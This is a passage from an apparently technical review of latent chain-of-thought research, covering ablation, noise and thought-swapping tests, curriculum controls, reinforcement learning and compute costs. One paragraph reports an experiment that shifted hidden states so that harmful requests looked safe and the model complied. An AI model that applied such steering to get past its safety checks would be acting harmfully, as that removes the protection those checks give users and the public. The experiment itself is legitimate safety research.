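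Training a separate model for each number of steps avoids this problem. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut models trained with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 latent steps all scored between 31.3% and 33.5%, while their speed-up fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times as the number of steps grew. The steps beyond the sixth therefore slowed the models without improving accuracy. The first six may still have been useful, since six steps can be enough for a short problem.

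Researchers can also disable one latent step at a time. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one step with zeros, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI, each with six steps, on GPT-2, a 1B Llama and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, several of the models changed 10 to 20% of their answers, or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the share was mostly below 10%. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others.

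A change of only 10 to 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the thoughts hardly matter, because the model may store the same information twice. If the second and third thoughts both contain the 3 from 21/7, erasing either one changes nothing, although erasing both would. Li, Bai and colleagues found that each step in a written chain mainly influenced the next one, while early latent steps often influenced much later ones directly. This makes such backups plausible, since information could get around a missing step. Removing all the steps at once avoids this problem, and it cut the accuracy of CODI on Llama nearly in half on GSM8K.

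The same researchers stopped the models after one to six steps and recorded the first step at which each answer was right. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved questions levelled off within a few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. This measure counts a question as solved from the first correct answer, even if later answers are wrong, so the share cannot fall. A model that guessed at random after each of the six steps would be right at least once on 74% of five-option questions. Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so the rise there is better evidence.

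### Adding noise

Noise tests leave the latent steps in place but corrupt their contents. Accuracy should fall if the answer depends on those contents. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

Cui and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of the latent token after the latent steps had finished, then let the model answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension, so the noise vector was more than 100 times as long as a typical thought vector and almost nothing of the original survived. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last token of a written chain. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the noise.

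| Method | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| CODI | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 |
| Written CoT | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 |

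(For Coconut on Llama, the paper's text gives the clean GSM8K score as about 34% instead of 37.0%.)

The ProsQA results agree with the removal test. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT kept nearly all their accuracy, while CoLaR fell to chance or near chance. On GSM8K, every method lost a lot of accuracy, but Coconut and CODI on Llama still answered 20.6% and 27.5% of the problems correctly. CODI's score is again close to the no-CoT baseline.

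With GPT-2, all four methods scored well below the no-CoT baseline, which Hao and colleagues reported as 16.5% and Shen and colleagues as 19.1%. The noise must therefore have damaged the models' ability to answer as well as the contents of the thoughts, so the GPT-2 results on GSM8K are weaker evidence of latent reasoning than the size of the drops suggests.

The comparison with written CoT is even weaker. A model that lost its reasoning on ProsQA would have to guess between two options and would score about 50%, but the written-CoT models scored 0.0% and 0.4%, so they were probably not naming either option. The placement of the noise is one likely reason. If the model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the chain, noise at that token directly disrupts the answer. In the latent methods, an end marker separates the thoughts from the answer. The near-zero scores therefore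 don't show that the written-CoT models relied on the chain's earlier steps.

Cui and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model attended to most while it wrote its answer. In a ProsQA example, the top ten were all in the question. In a GSM8K example about selling duck eggs, most of the top ten were latent tokens. This is the same split between the two tasks, but it rests on one example of each.

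### Does closer supervision prevent shortcuts?

Cui and colleagues conclude that, compared with loose supervision, giving each latent step its own target discourages shortcuts but leaves less room for alternative solutions. The evidence that it discourages shortcuts is mixed, and the earlier results on the diversity of answers only partly fit the claim that it leaves less room for alternatives.

CoLaR fits the trade-off well, since it is closely supervised and depended on its latent steps in every test. SIM-CoT fits less well, even though it too has a target for every step. On GSM8K with Llama, noise lowered its accuracy more than CODI's, as the trade-off predicts. But on ProsQA it kept 97.6% of its accuracy, almost as much as the loosely supervised methods. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, loosely supervised Coconut lost 89% of its accuracy, slightly more than SIM-CoT's 83%.

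A method can also depend on its latent steps and still perform poorly. CoLaR needed its latent steps to score 25.2% on GSM8K with Llama and 18.4% with GPT-2, and both scores are below Shen and colleagues' no-CoT baselines for the same models. Cui and colleagues fixed CoLaR's compression at five tokens per vector, and another setting might do better.

Another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that the crucial factor is whether training lets the model practise going straight from question to answer. Ordinary Coconut training includes the final answer in every example, even in the early stages. When training GPT-2 on ProsQA, Cui and colleagues kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step, not the rest of the solution or the answer.

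With either change alone, the model kept about 94 to 95% accuracy under noise. With both, it scored 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. As with the from-scratch models, a score so far below 50% suggests that the model stopped naming either option, perhaps because it had learned to name intermediate categories. Still, the two changes together made a pretrained GPT-2 depend on its thoughts, and lowered its accuracy by only about four points. Pretraining therefore can't be the whole reason fine-tuned models ignore their latent steps.

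### Swapping thoughts between problems

One can test whether latent thoughts hold intermediate results by replacing them with thoughts from another problem. If the original thoughts hold such results, the swap should change the answer. The replacements look normal but have the wrong contents, whereas random noise produces vectors that the model has never encountered.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave each model five latent tokens, and swapped those tokens among 1,000 questions. They also swapped the written steps of models using CoT. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed.

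| Model | Written CoT, accuracy | Written CoT, answers changed | Coconut, accuracy | Coconut, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders with very little influence on the answer. The accuracy figures support this, but the thoughts were not completely inert. Llama 3 8B changed its answer on 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the gains and losses happened to cancel out. (Llama 2 7B's 75.2% with written steps is identical to the score of the much stronger Qwen model, so it may be a reporting error.)

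The choice of test limits the conclusion. The models learned to use latent tokens on ProntoQA, the easy logic dataset, not on MMLU. MMLU may also need little step-by-step reasoning, since written CoT scored only 1.9 points higher than Coconut with Llama 3 8B and scored lower with Falcon. If a model can mostly recall the answer from its training, swapping its latent tokens should have little effect, even if it can reason with them on harder problems.

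The large drop for written CoT also has a simple explanation. A chain borrowed from another question may state or strongly imply that question's answer, and the model may copy it. Copying would make the model right about 25% of the time by chance and change about 75% of its answers. Llama 2 and Falcon come within two points of both figures, but random guessing by a confused model would produce the same numbers. So the drop shows that written text strongly influences the answer, but not that the model normally works through the steps.

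A swap in arithmetic would be more informative, because the experimenter can predict the new answer. Suppose a model is solving the spoons problem, where one spoon costs $3 and the question asks for the cost of five. The experimenter inserts the thoughts from a problem in which one spoon costs $4. If the thoughts hold the unit price and the model uses it, the answer should change from 15 to 20. If the answer stays at 15, the model probably computed it from the question. A meaningless answer would suggest that the swap had only disrupted the model's computation.

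Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect whether a request was harmful, then moved the hidden states just far enough to make harmful requests look safe, so that the model would comply. With Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they altered the written steps and 5% when they altered the latent tokens. With Qwen, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. The test is weak evidence about latent reasoning because it involves safety rather than problem solving, and because five written steps contain far more than five tokens, which gave the experimenters many more places to intervene.

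### Planting misleading cues

The tests so far check whether a model uses its latent steps. Another test is to plant a cue in the training data that gives away the answer, then remove or reverse it at test time. Accuracy should drop only if the model has learned the cue instead of learning to reason.

In the first of two experiments with Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues made option C the correct answer to about 75% of the MMLU training questions and kept the test questions balanced. The Coconut model's accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training.

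The second experiment used HotpotQA, which asks open-ended questions that require combining facts. The researchers placed a long passage about the correct answer before each training question, without saying that it was the answer. A model could therefore learn to name the passage's subject without reading the question, and the Coconut model did almost exactly that. It answered nearly every question correctly when the passage was about the correct answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost none when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

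These results show that Coconut doesn't protect a model from learning shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues trained no written-CoT model on the same data, so the results can't establish whether latent steps cause the shortcuts. Almost any model will probably learn a cue that predicts the answer perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues cite the timing of a rise in one type of error as evidence against the latent steps. After the first round of training, which used only written steps, 20% of errors followed a misleading passage. That share rose to nearly 100% in the second round, when the first latent tokens appeared. But by then the model had also seen the cue twice as often. Training a written-CoT model for the same number of rounds would separate the effect of the latent tokens from that of the extra exposure.

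### What the tests mean for ProsQA

Coconut's lead on ProsQA was the strongest experimental evidence that latent steps could beat written ones. But removing the latent steps from similar models barely changes their accuracy, so those steps can't be doing the search when the model answers.

The latent steps could still have helped during training, even if the trained model no longer needs them. Hao and colleagues' results make this unlikely. Their version without latent steps went through the same staged training and scored 95.5%, so staged training alone produced 18.8 of the 20.3 points that Coconut gained over the no-CoT baseline.

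Staged training may help so much because the model learns from the written solutions, while the no-CoT baseline has to learn the whole route from question to answer at once. The staged model also doesn't write out a route when it answers, so it avoids the made-up links and wrong turns that led to errors in the written chains.

The model may have learned to reason through the questions without the latent steps, since ProsQA routes are short and a 12-layer network might be able to follow several links in one forward pass. It may instead rely on some surface pattern in the questions. Removing the latent steps can't show which explanation is right, because the model wouldn't need them in either case.

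Written CoT also seems to do better with larger models. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 98.3% with written chains and 100% with Coconut, a difference of only 1.7 points for latent steps to account for. GPT-2's poor written chains may explain much of the original gap of nearly 20 points.

The evidence from models trained from scratch still holds. These models depend on their latent thoughts, and their hidden states show several candidate nodes at once, as in Zhu and colleagues' theory. Latent search is therefore possible on this kind of task, but the original ProsQA result isn't an example of it.

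Future comparisons could avoid the confusion by giving the same staged training to a model without latent steps. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), which trains continuous thoughts with a curriculum of increasingly difficult graph problems, includes such a control. It also tests a model with continuous thoughts but no curriculum. With both controls, a researcher can see how much of any gain comes from the thoughts, how much comes from the curriculum, and whether each needs the other.

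### Four requirements for a latent thought

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, examine what the thoughts contain. Papers on latent reasoning often claim that a thought can replace written reasoning, compress it, keep different meanings apart and hold several possible answers. Seddik and Fard turn these claims into four requirements:

- Causality: if the thought replaces the written reasoning, the model's predictions for the text that follows stay the same.
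- Minimality: the thought keeps what the output needs and discards everything else in the question. If a question about whether 13 is prime opens with a sentence about Hamlet, the thought should drop Hamlet.
- Separability: questions whose answers differ in meaning have distinguishable thoughts.
- Stability: the thought stays the same when only the wording of the output changes, and it reflects the model's uncertainty between different answers.

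They define a "valid" space of thoughts and prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a model has one exactly when it meets the strictest form of all four requirements. They also prove that no three of the requirements imply the fourth. The practical tests use looser versions of the requirements, because nobody can compute the exact quantities for a real model.

For causality, let D(T) be the average difference between the model's predictions after the written reasoning and its predictions after the thought T. They measure the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With D(∅) for the difference when the model gets no reasoning at all, the share of reasoning that the thought recovers is

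R(T) = 1 − D(T)/D(∅)

The written text scores 100%, and an empty thought scores 0%. A method passes if its score is closer to 100% than to the score of random vectors put in place of the thoughts.

In the minimality test, the model tries to produce the output from the thought alone, and to restate the question from the thought and the output. An ideal thought would score 100% on the first task and 0% on the second. To measure separability, a linear map predicts the output's meaning from each thought. The score is how often the prediction is closer to the outputs for the same question than to those for another question, so chance is 50%.

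In the stability test, the model answers each question eight times, and software groups the answers by meaning. The test then checks whether one can predict from the thought which questions got answers with different meanings, where chance is again 50%. The test covers only the uncertainty part of stability, since Seddik and Fard don't yet have a measure for changes of wording. To pass separability or stability, a thought has to do better than an embedding of the question text.

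Seddik and Fard tested three trained methods on GSM8K. The table gives scores in per cent.

| | CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | SIM-CoT, Llama-3.2-1B | CoLaR, Llama-3.2-1B | CODI, GPT-2 | SIM-CoT, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recovered | 89.0 | 92.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| Same, with random vectors | 64.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Same, with another question's thoughts | 39.9 | 45.8 | −104 | 55.5 | 38.6 |
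| Output information (minimality) | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.3 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Separability | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.5 |
| Same, from the question text | 91.3 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| Stability | 79.0 | 80.8 | 62.6 | 78.5 | 80.6 |
| Same, from the question text | 56.4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 |

CODI and SIM-CoT meet every requirement except minimality. CoLaR fails both minimality and causality, and it passes stability by only about two points. Three methods that need no training, including Soft Thinking and an untrained version of Coconut's loop, fail all four requirements, and some of their latent thoughts are worse than having none. With 128 latent steps, the untrained loop on Llama-3.1-8B scored −358% on causality, while random vectors scored 17%.

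The causality scores for CODI and SIM-CoT are less impressive when compared with the controls. On Llama, random vectors recover 64% and 74% of the reasoning, perhaps because much of an answer is fixed wording that the model can predict without knowing the number. The right thoughts add between 18 and 38 points over the better of the two controls, which is a real contribution but much smaller than one might infer from a score of 92%.

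CoLaR's failure is compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that it relied on its latent steps more than any other method, because the two tests measure different things. When CoLaR was given another question's thoughts, it scored −104%, which means its predictions were about twice as far from the target as with no thoughts. So CoLaR's thoughts do influence its answers, but they are a poor substitute for the written reasoning.

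The minimality results are harder to interpret. SIM-CoT's thoughts on Llama recover 92% of the reasoning in one test but only 10% of the output information in another. The second test uses a prompt that was not used in training, so the model may be unable to output what its thoughts contain. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

A thought could also pass these tests without doing any reasoning. Suppose a model computes the answer while processing the question and copies it into every thought, as the fine-tuned Coconut models seem to do on ProsQA. Those thoughts could replace the written reasoning, and they would differ between questions with different answers. A researcher would still have to remove the thoughts and see whether the model could answer without them to find out where the computation happened.

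## What must be held equal for a comparison to be fair?

Even when a model uses its latent steps, its lead over a baseline may come from something else, such as richer training data, a gentler training schedule or more computation per answer. A fair comparison holds these factors equal or measures how much each one contributes.

### Separating the curriculum from the thoughts

Most latent reasoners learn from written solutions, while the usual no-CoT baseline learns only from questions and answers. Hao and colleagues trained several variants of Coconut on GPT-2 that help separate the effect of the written solutions from the effect of the latent thoughts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

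| | Curriculum of written solutions | Extra positions before the answer | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline | No | None | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens | No | Pauses | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Coconut without curriculum | No | Thoughts | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum only | Yes | None | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | Yes | Pauses | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
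| Coconut | Yes | Thoughts | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

Without the curriculum, neither pause tokens nor continuous thoughts improved on direct answers. On ProntoQA, the thoughts even pulled accuracy down from 93.8% to 52.4%, which is close to guessing. (The pause-token score on that dataset varied by 21 points between runs, so it means little.)

On GSM8K, the curriculum alone adds 5.1 points to the accuracy of the no-CoT baseline, pause tokens add another 2.5, and feeding hidden states back adds a further 10.0. More than half of Coconut's gain on arithmetic therefore depends on the feedback. On the two logic datasets, the curriculum accounts for nearly all of the gain, and replacing pause tokens with fed-back hidden states changes accuracy by less than half a point.

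The thoughts add less when the model without them is trained with a better curriculum. Yuntian Deng and colleagues' original method, which removes the written solution token by token rather than step by step, reached 30.0% on GSM8K with no thoughts and no extra positions. Coconut leads that model by 4.1 points instead of 12.5. The 30.0% comes from Deng and colleagues' paper, so other training details may also differ.

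Hao and colleagues trained their no-curriculum variant of Coconut on the last stage from the start, where no written steps remain, so it lost the written solutions as well as the gradual schedule. Its failure shows that Coconut needs more than questions and answers, but not that the stages must come in a fixed order. One control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tests this more directly by keeping Coconut's feedback and number of thoughts and changing only the order in which training draws on the stages. Cui and colleagues' results also suggest that a strict order isn't essential, since mixing early-stage examples into later stages raised Coconut's accuracy.

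The two main scores seem reliable. Zhang and colleagues re-ran Coconut and written CoT under the original settings and got scores within 1.2 points of the originals on all three datasets.

### Why written solutions help a model that doesn't write

According to Zou and colleagues, Coconut needs a curriculum. A model trained directly on answers has to learn from latent states it generated itself, which don't match the states of a valid line of reasoning. They argue that this mismatch guarantees failure, and that the curriculum removes it by gradually moving the model from written steps to latent ones.

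Latent reasoning does not always require training in stages. CODI, trained without stages, nearly matched written CoT on GSM8K with GPT-2, although it still learned from written solutions. Looped language models learn from ordinary text. It is safer to conclude that continuous thoughts need some guidance besides the final answer. One way to provide it is to remove written steps in stages, and another is to change the mix of problems from stage to stage, as *Learn Your Own Thoughts* does.

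Written solutions can also determine whether a model succeeds, even one that never uses latent steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for a task called k-parity in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. The input is a row of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model has to work out which k from examples.

Learning which k positions multiply to give the answer is very hard from answers alone, because finding only some of them doesn't improve accuracy. If k is 8 and the model has found seven, the product of those seven still matches the answer only half the time. Earlier work by Kim and Suzuki showed that when gradients contain some error, gradient-based training does no better than guessing unless it gets an unrealistically large number of examples or updates.

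A written solution breaks the product into small pieces. With k = 8, it gives the products of four pairs, then combines those into two products, and then into the final answer. Huang and colleagues' curriculum blanks out one level of the solution at a time:

- In stage 1, the whole solution is visible. The first layer learns which two earlier values each product comes from.
- In stage 2, the four pair products are blank. The first layer now computes them, and the second layer learns to combine the results.
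- In stage 3, only the final answer is left to predict, and the third layer learns to produce it.

For k numbers, this takes log₂k stages and a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. Removing one intermediate value at a time would take k − 1 stages, or seven in the example. The finished model answers in a single forward pass.

The network trained with the curriculum solves the task, while an identical network trained only on answers guesses, even though both are equally expressive and do the same amount of computation per question. So a latent reasoner's lead over a no-CoT baseline doesn't show that its latent steps help unless the baseline went through the same curriculum. Because Huang and colleagues keep the blanks in the input, their finished model corresponds to the row for a curriculum with pause tokens.

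The proof depends on a simplified transformer that suits the task unusually well. It has one layer for each level of the solution, a fixed function for multiplication, and an attention mask that already reflects which level each position belongs to. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer with only one layer, where the written steps are running products.

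Models internalise the reasoning for some tasks much better than for others. On ProsQA, the curriculum alone brought GPT-2 close to Coconut's score. On GSM8K, the same curriculum closed about a fifth of the gap between direct answers and written CoT, and Deng and colleagues' version of it closed about half.

### Reinforcement learning on one side or both

Developers usually train models that reason in writing further with reinforcement learning, but they have trained most latent reasoners only to imitate written solutions. Comparing a model that has had reinforcement learning with one that hasn't favours the first, whichever way it reasons.

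Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to latent steps because it requires a probability for each step. The model assigns one to every written token, but not to a continuous thought, which is just a vector. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a probability using dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the values in the network. Four runs at each step give slightly different thoughts, whose average and spread define a bell curve. The curve gives a probability for the thought that the model used. If the final answer is right, training moves the average towards that thought. A small extra output learns when to stop, with a limit of 12 steps.

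You et al. applied this to trained Coconut and CODI models and tested them on three sets of arithmetic problems. The largest gain was in Pass@8, where one right answer in eight attempts is enough. For Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, Pass@8 rose from 45.0% to 57.1% on MultiArith. Single-answer accuracy without dropout changed much less. CODI on the same Llama model went from 55.22% to 55.27% on GSM8K. With GPT-2, CODI gained about half a percentage point, but its average number of latent steps rose from 6 to 11.8.

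These gains also took a lot of training. Over the maximum of 40,000 updates, each with 64 questions and eight attempts per question, the model generates about 20 million latent chains.

You et al. report that CODI with reinforcement learning beats written CoT by 1.17 points on GSM8K and uses 75% fewer steps. But the written-CoT model got no reinforcement learning, and CODI was already 1.12 points ahead without it. The written-CoT baseline is also low at 54.1%, while Shen et al. and Cui et al. both got about 61.6% from written CoT with a Llama of the same size. Written CoT still had the higher average across all three datasets, at 56.3% compared with 55.0% for CODI.

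Another experiment in the same paper compares the two methods more evenly. The latent model feeds back averaged token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, and the written-CoT model also gets reinforcement learning, using a standard algorithm called GRPO. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, the latent model scored 46.7% and the written-CoT model 45.6%. The latent model's chains were slightly longer (257 steps against 239), and the written-CoT model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (87.6% against 82.0%).

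*Latent-GRPO* (2026) compares its method with written chains trained by reinforcement learning. It reports stable gains with much shorter chains, but only after changes to the GRPO algorithm. Applying GRPO directly to latent steps was unstable, partly because random exploration can produce vectors unlike any the model has learned to use.

Even when the latent and written-reasoning models both receive reinforcement learning, a gain may be unrelated to the latent steps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model trained with a latent-thought curriculum and then with reinforcement learning. Tests before and after the second phase found no sign that the model relied on the content of its thoughts, so the paper attributes the effect of reinforcement learning mainly to changes in the network's weights. Crediting the thoughts with a gain would require a comparison with a model that had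 the same reinforcement learning but no latent steps.

### Counting the cost of an answer

Papers on latent reasoning often measure efficiency in tokens or steps, but the number of steps can fall by much more than the amount of computation. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, while training takes about six. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses the same rule.

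GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so each token takes about 0.25 billion operations. Suppose a GSM8K question has 60 tokens. Hao and colleagues' written chains averaged 25 tokens including the answer, and Coconut averaged 8.2, made up of six thoughts and a short answer. The table also includes a hypothetical GPT-2 that runs all its layers four times for every token. The last column shows the memory needed for the attention data that later tokens look up, assuming 16-bit numbers.

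| | Positions processed | Operations, billions | Passes in sequence | Attention memory, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline | 62 | 16 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Six pause tokens | 68 | 17 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Coconut | 68 | 17 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Written CoT | 85 | 21 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Seven written chains and a vote | 235 | 59 | 25 | 8.7 |
| Four loops, direct answer | 62 | 62 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Four loops, written CoT | 85 | 85 | 100 | 12.5 |

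Coconut needs a third as many sequential passes as written CoT but uses only 20% fewer operations. Most of the operations go into processing the question, which takes 15 billion with either method. The model processes the question's 60 tokens in parallel, so this step adds many operations but only one pass.

The saving depends heavily on how long the question and the written chain are. With a 600-token question, Coconut would save less than 3% of the operations. If the written solution had 195 tokens, the average length in Lee and colleagues' training data, the saving would be 73%. A researcher can therefore make the same latent method look better or worse by choosing a wordier or terser written chain as the baseline.

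The counting rule includes the output matrix, which holds about 39 million of GPT-2's parameters, at every position, but the model needs that matrix only to generate a token. Counting it only where the model generates a token raises Coconut's saving from 20% to about 28%.

Looping increases the number of operations because each loop processes every position again. With four loops, a direct answer takes about three times as many operations as written CoT, although it needs only about a third as many sequential passes. If only half of the layers were in the loop, the total would be about 39 billion operations, still nearly twice as many as written CoT. But a short chain of equations takes relatively few operations. If all the layers loop four times, a written chain takes more operations than the loops once it passes about 190 tokens, and current reasoning models often write thousands.

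Training follows a similar pattern. By the last stage of Coconut's curriculum, each GSM8K example takes seven forward passes in sequence, which slows training. But the total number of operations hardly changes, because storing the attention data avoids repeating the arithmetic.

### Does a loop take as long as a written step?

Xu and Sato count one loop and one written token as equal steps because memory access, not arithmetic, usually limits how fast a model generates text.

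To write one token, GPT-2 fetches all its weights from memory, about 250 megabytes at 16 bits per number, and does 0.25 billion operations, or one per byte. A modern AI chip can do a few hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it is idle most of the time. A loop over 60 positions fetches the same weights once and uses some of that idle time to do 60 times as much arithmetic.

This holds for one user with a fairly short question. With a question of several thousand tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and a loop becomes slower than a written step. It also fails on a busy server, which fetches the weights once to write tokens for hundreds of users, so the chip has little idle time and the extra operations slow everyone down. Xu and Sato's equivalence is reasonable for estimating how long one person waits, but not what it costs a company to run the service.

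Measured speeds avoid these assumptions if the systems are otherwise alike. In *Uni-LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot controller that reasons in latent steps makes 16.5 decisions per second, 15 times as many as an earlier model that generates intermediate images. But the two differ in more than how they reason. Five other controllers in the same table use no reasoning steps, yet their speeds range from 6.1 to 13.8 decisions per second. Kang and colleagues' controller is 7% faster than the most similar model, which has the same base network and training demonstrations, but that model also reasons in latent steps.

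### What a loop is worth at equal training cost

Looped models look better or worse than ordinary ones depending on what the comparison holds equal. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), citing *Parcae* (2026), reports that looped models predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. But a looped model of the same size does more computation per token, both in training and in use.

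Schwethelm and colleagues held computation per token roughly equal. They trained 116 models that each ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers, while the looped ones repeated a shared block two, four or eight times. The block got smaller as the number of loops rose, so models with more loops had fewer parameters.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

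L = E + A(N₁ + rᵠN₂)⁻ᵅ + BD⁻ᵝ

Here N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the loop, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The exponent φ measures how much the extra loops help. If φ is 1, running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks, and if φ is 0, the extra loops add nothing.

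The result was φ = 0.46, with a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.53, so four loops of one block are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. With the same training computation, models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary ones, so they gave the correct next token roughly 5 to 8% less probability. The gap was about the same (0.061) in a test with 20 times as much computation.

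Many developers save computation when training looped models by letting the training signal travel back through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. When Schwethelm and colleagues tried this, loss improved because the saved computation let them train on more data, but each loop contributed less, and φ fell to 0.38. Adding parallel channels that carry information between loops raised φ to 0.65. However, the ordinary models didn't get these channels, and the researchers acknowledge that those models might have improved too.

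It is unclear how far these results apply to reasoning. On maths word problems and simple reasoning tests, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models of this size. They cite earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues in which, with equal training computation, looped models did worse than ordinary ones on loss and factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. If that pattern holds for larger models, φ understates the value of loops for reasoning.

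The benefit of looping may also stay modest as models grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* points out that no change to a network's depth has been shown to improve the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly loss falls with size. So far, looping lowers loss but doesn't make it fall faster as models grow. In the formula above, rᵠ grows without limit, but Schwethelm and colleagues describe it as an approximation for up to 16 loops. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which covers models that use only some of their parameters for each token, bounds the effect of looping.

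*Parcae* reports that a model trained with more loops on average needs more loops at answer time to reach the same quality, so a user can't save money by running fewer loops without losing quality.

### The baselines that a claim needs

Each of the following baselines tests a different explanation for a latent reasoner's lead.

- A no-CoT model that went through the same curriculum tests whether the written solutions explain the lead. An ordinary no-CoT baseline is useful as well, because it shows how much there was to gain. Suleymanzade, in *Limits of Continuous Chain of Thought*, gives GSM8K scores of 52.4% for CODI and 55.3% for written CoT with a 1B model. They look nearly equal, but the same model gets 27.6% by answering at once, so only about half of CODI's score needs any explanation.
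- Pause tokens, in the same number as the thoughts and with the same curriculum, test whether extra positions are enough, at almost exactly Coconut's cost in operations.
- Written CoT shortened to the same budget tests whether the advantage comes from brevity. In the worked example, Coconut's budget would pay for about eight written tokens, enough for one short equation and an answer.
- Several sampled written chains with a majority vote test whether the same computation would do more good elsewhere. The operations for a direct answer with four loops would pay for about seven written chains, which can run side by side.
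- An ordinary model with the same depth or the same total computation tests whether looping is better than adding layers. If it has the same depth, it also has more parameters, so it shows what sharing layers costs. A model with the same parameters and no loops shows what the loops add.

Researchers often omit a baseline that samples several written chains. Zou et al.'s theorems on exploration cover only a single written chain, and they note that sampling several adds exploration. You et al. report how often their main latent models succeed at least once in 16 attempts, but their table gives only one attempt for written CoT. A latent model that gets 16 attempts should be compared with a written-CoT model that also gets 16, or as many as the same computation allows.

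Zhu and colleagues trained a deeper baseline on ProsQA, a 12-layer written-CoT model, and it still lost to their two-layer Coconut model. The extra depth therefore didn't make up for the disadvantage of written chains. A 12-layer no-CoT model trained with Coconut's curriculum would have been a stricter test, since Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 did very well when trained that way.

### Curves instead of single scores

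On GSM8K, written CoT is more accurate than Coconut but uses three times as many tokens, so a single score for each method can't settle which is better. A fair comparison also needs to show how accurate written CoT is when limited to Coconut's eight tokens, or whether Coconut could match written CoT's full accuracy with more latent thoughts. To find out, researchers have to run each method at several token budgets and plot accuracy against tokens used.

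Hao and colleagues drew part of such a curve. They trained written-CoT models to skip the first one, two or three steps of each solution, or all of them. Accuracy fell quickly, but it fell much less when two continuous thoughts replaced each missing step. This is better evidence for Coconut than the headline scores. But the test shortened the chains by removing their opening steps, which later steps often need, and a model trained to keep only the important numbers might lose less accuracy. Deng and colleagues reached 30.0% accuracy with no written steps, which also suggests that better training could improve accuracy when written chains are short.

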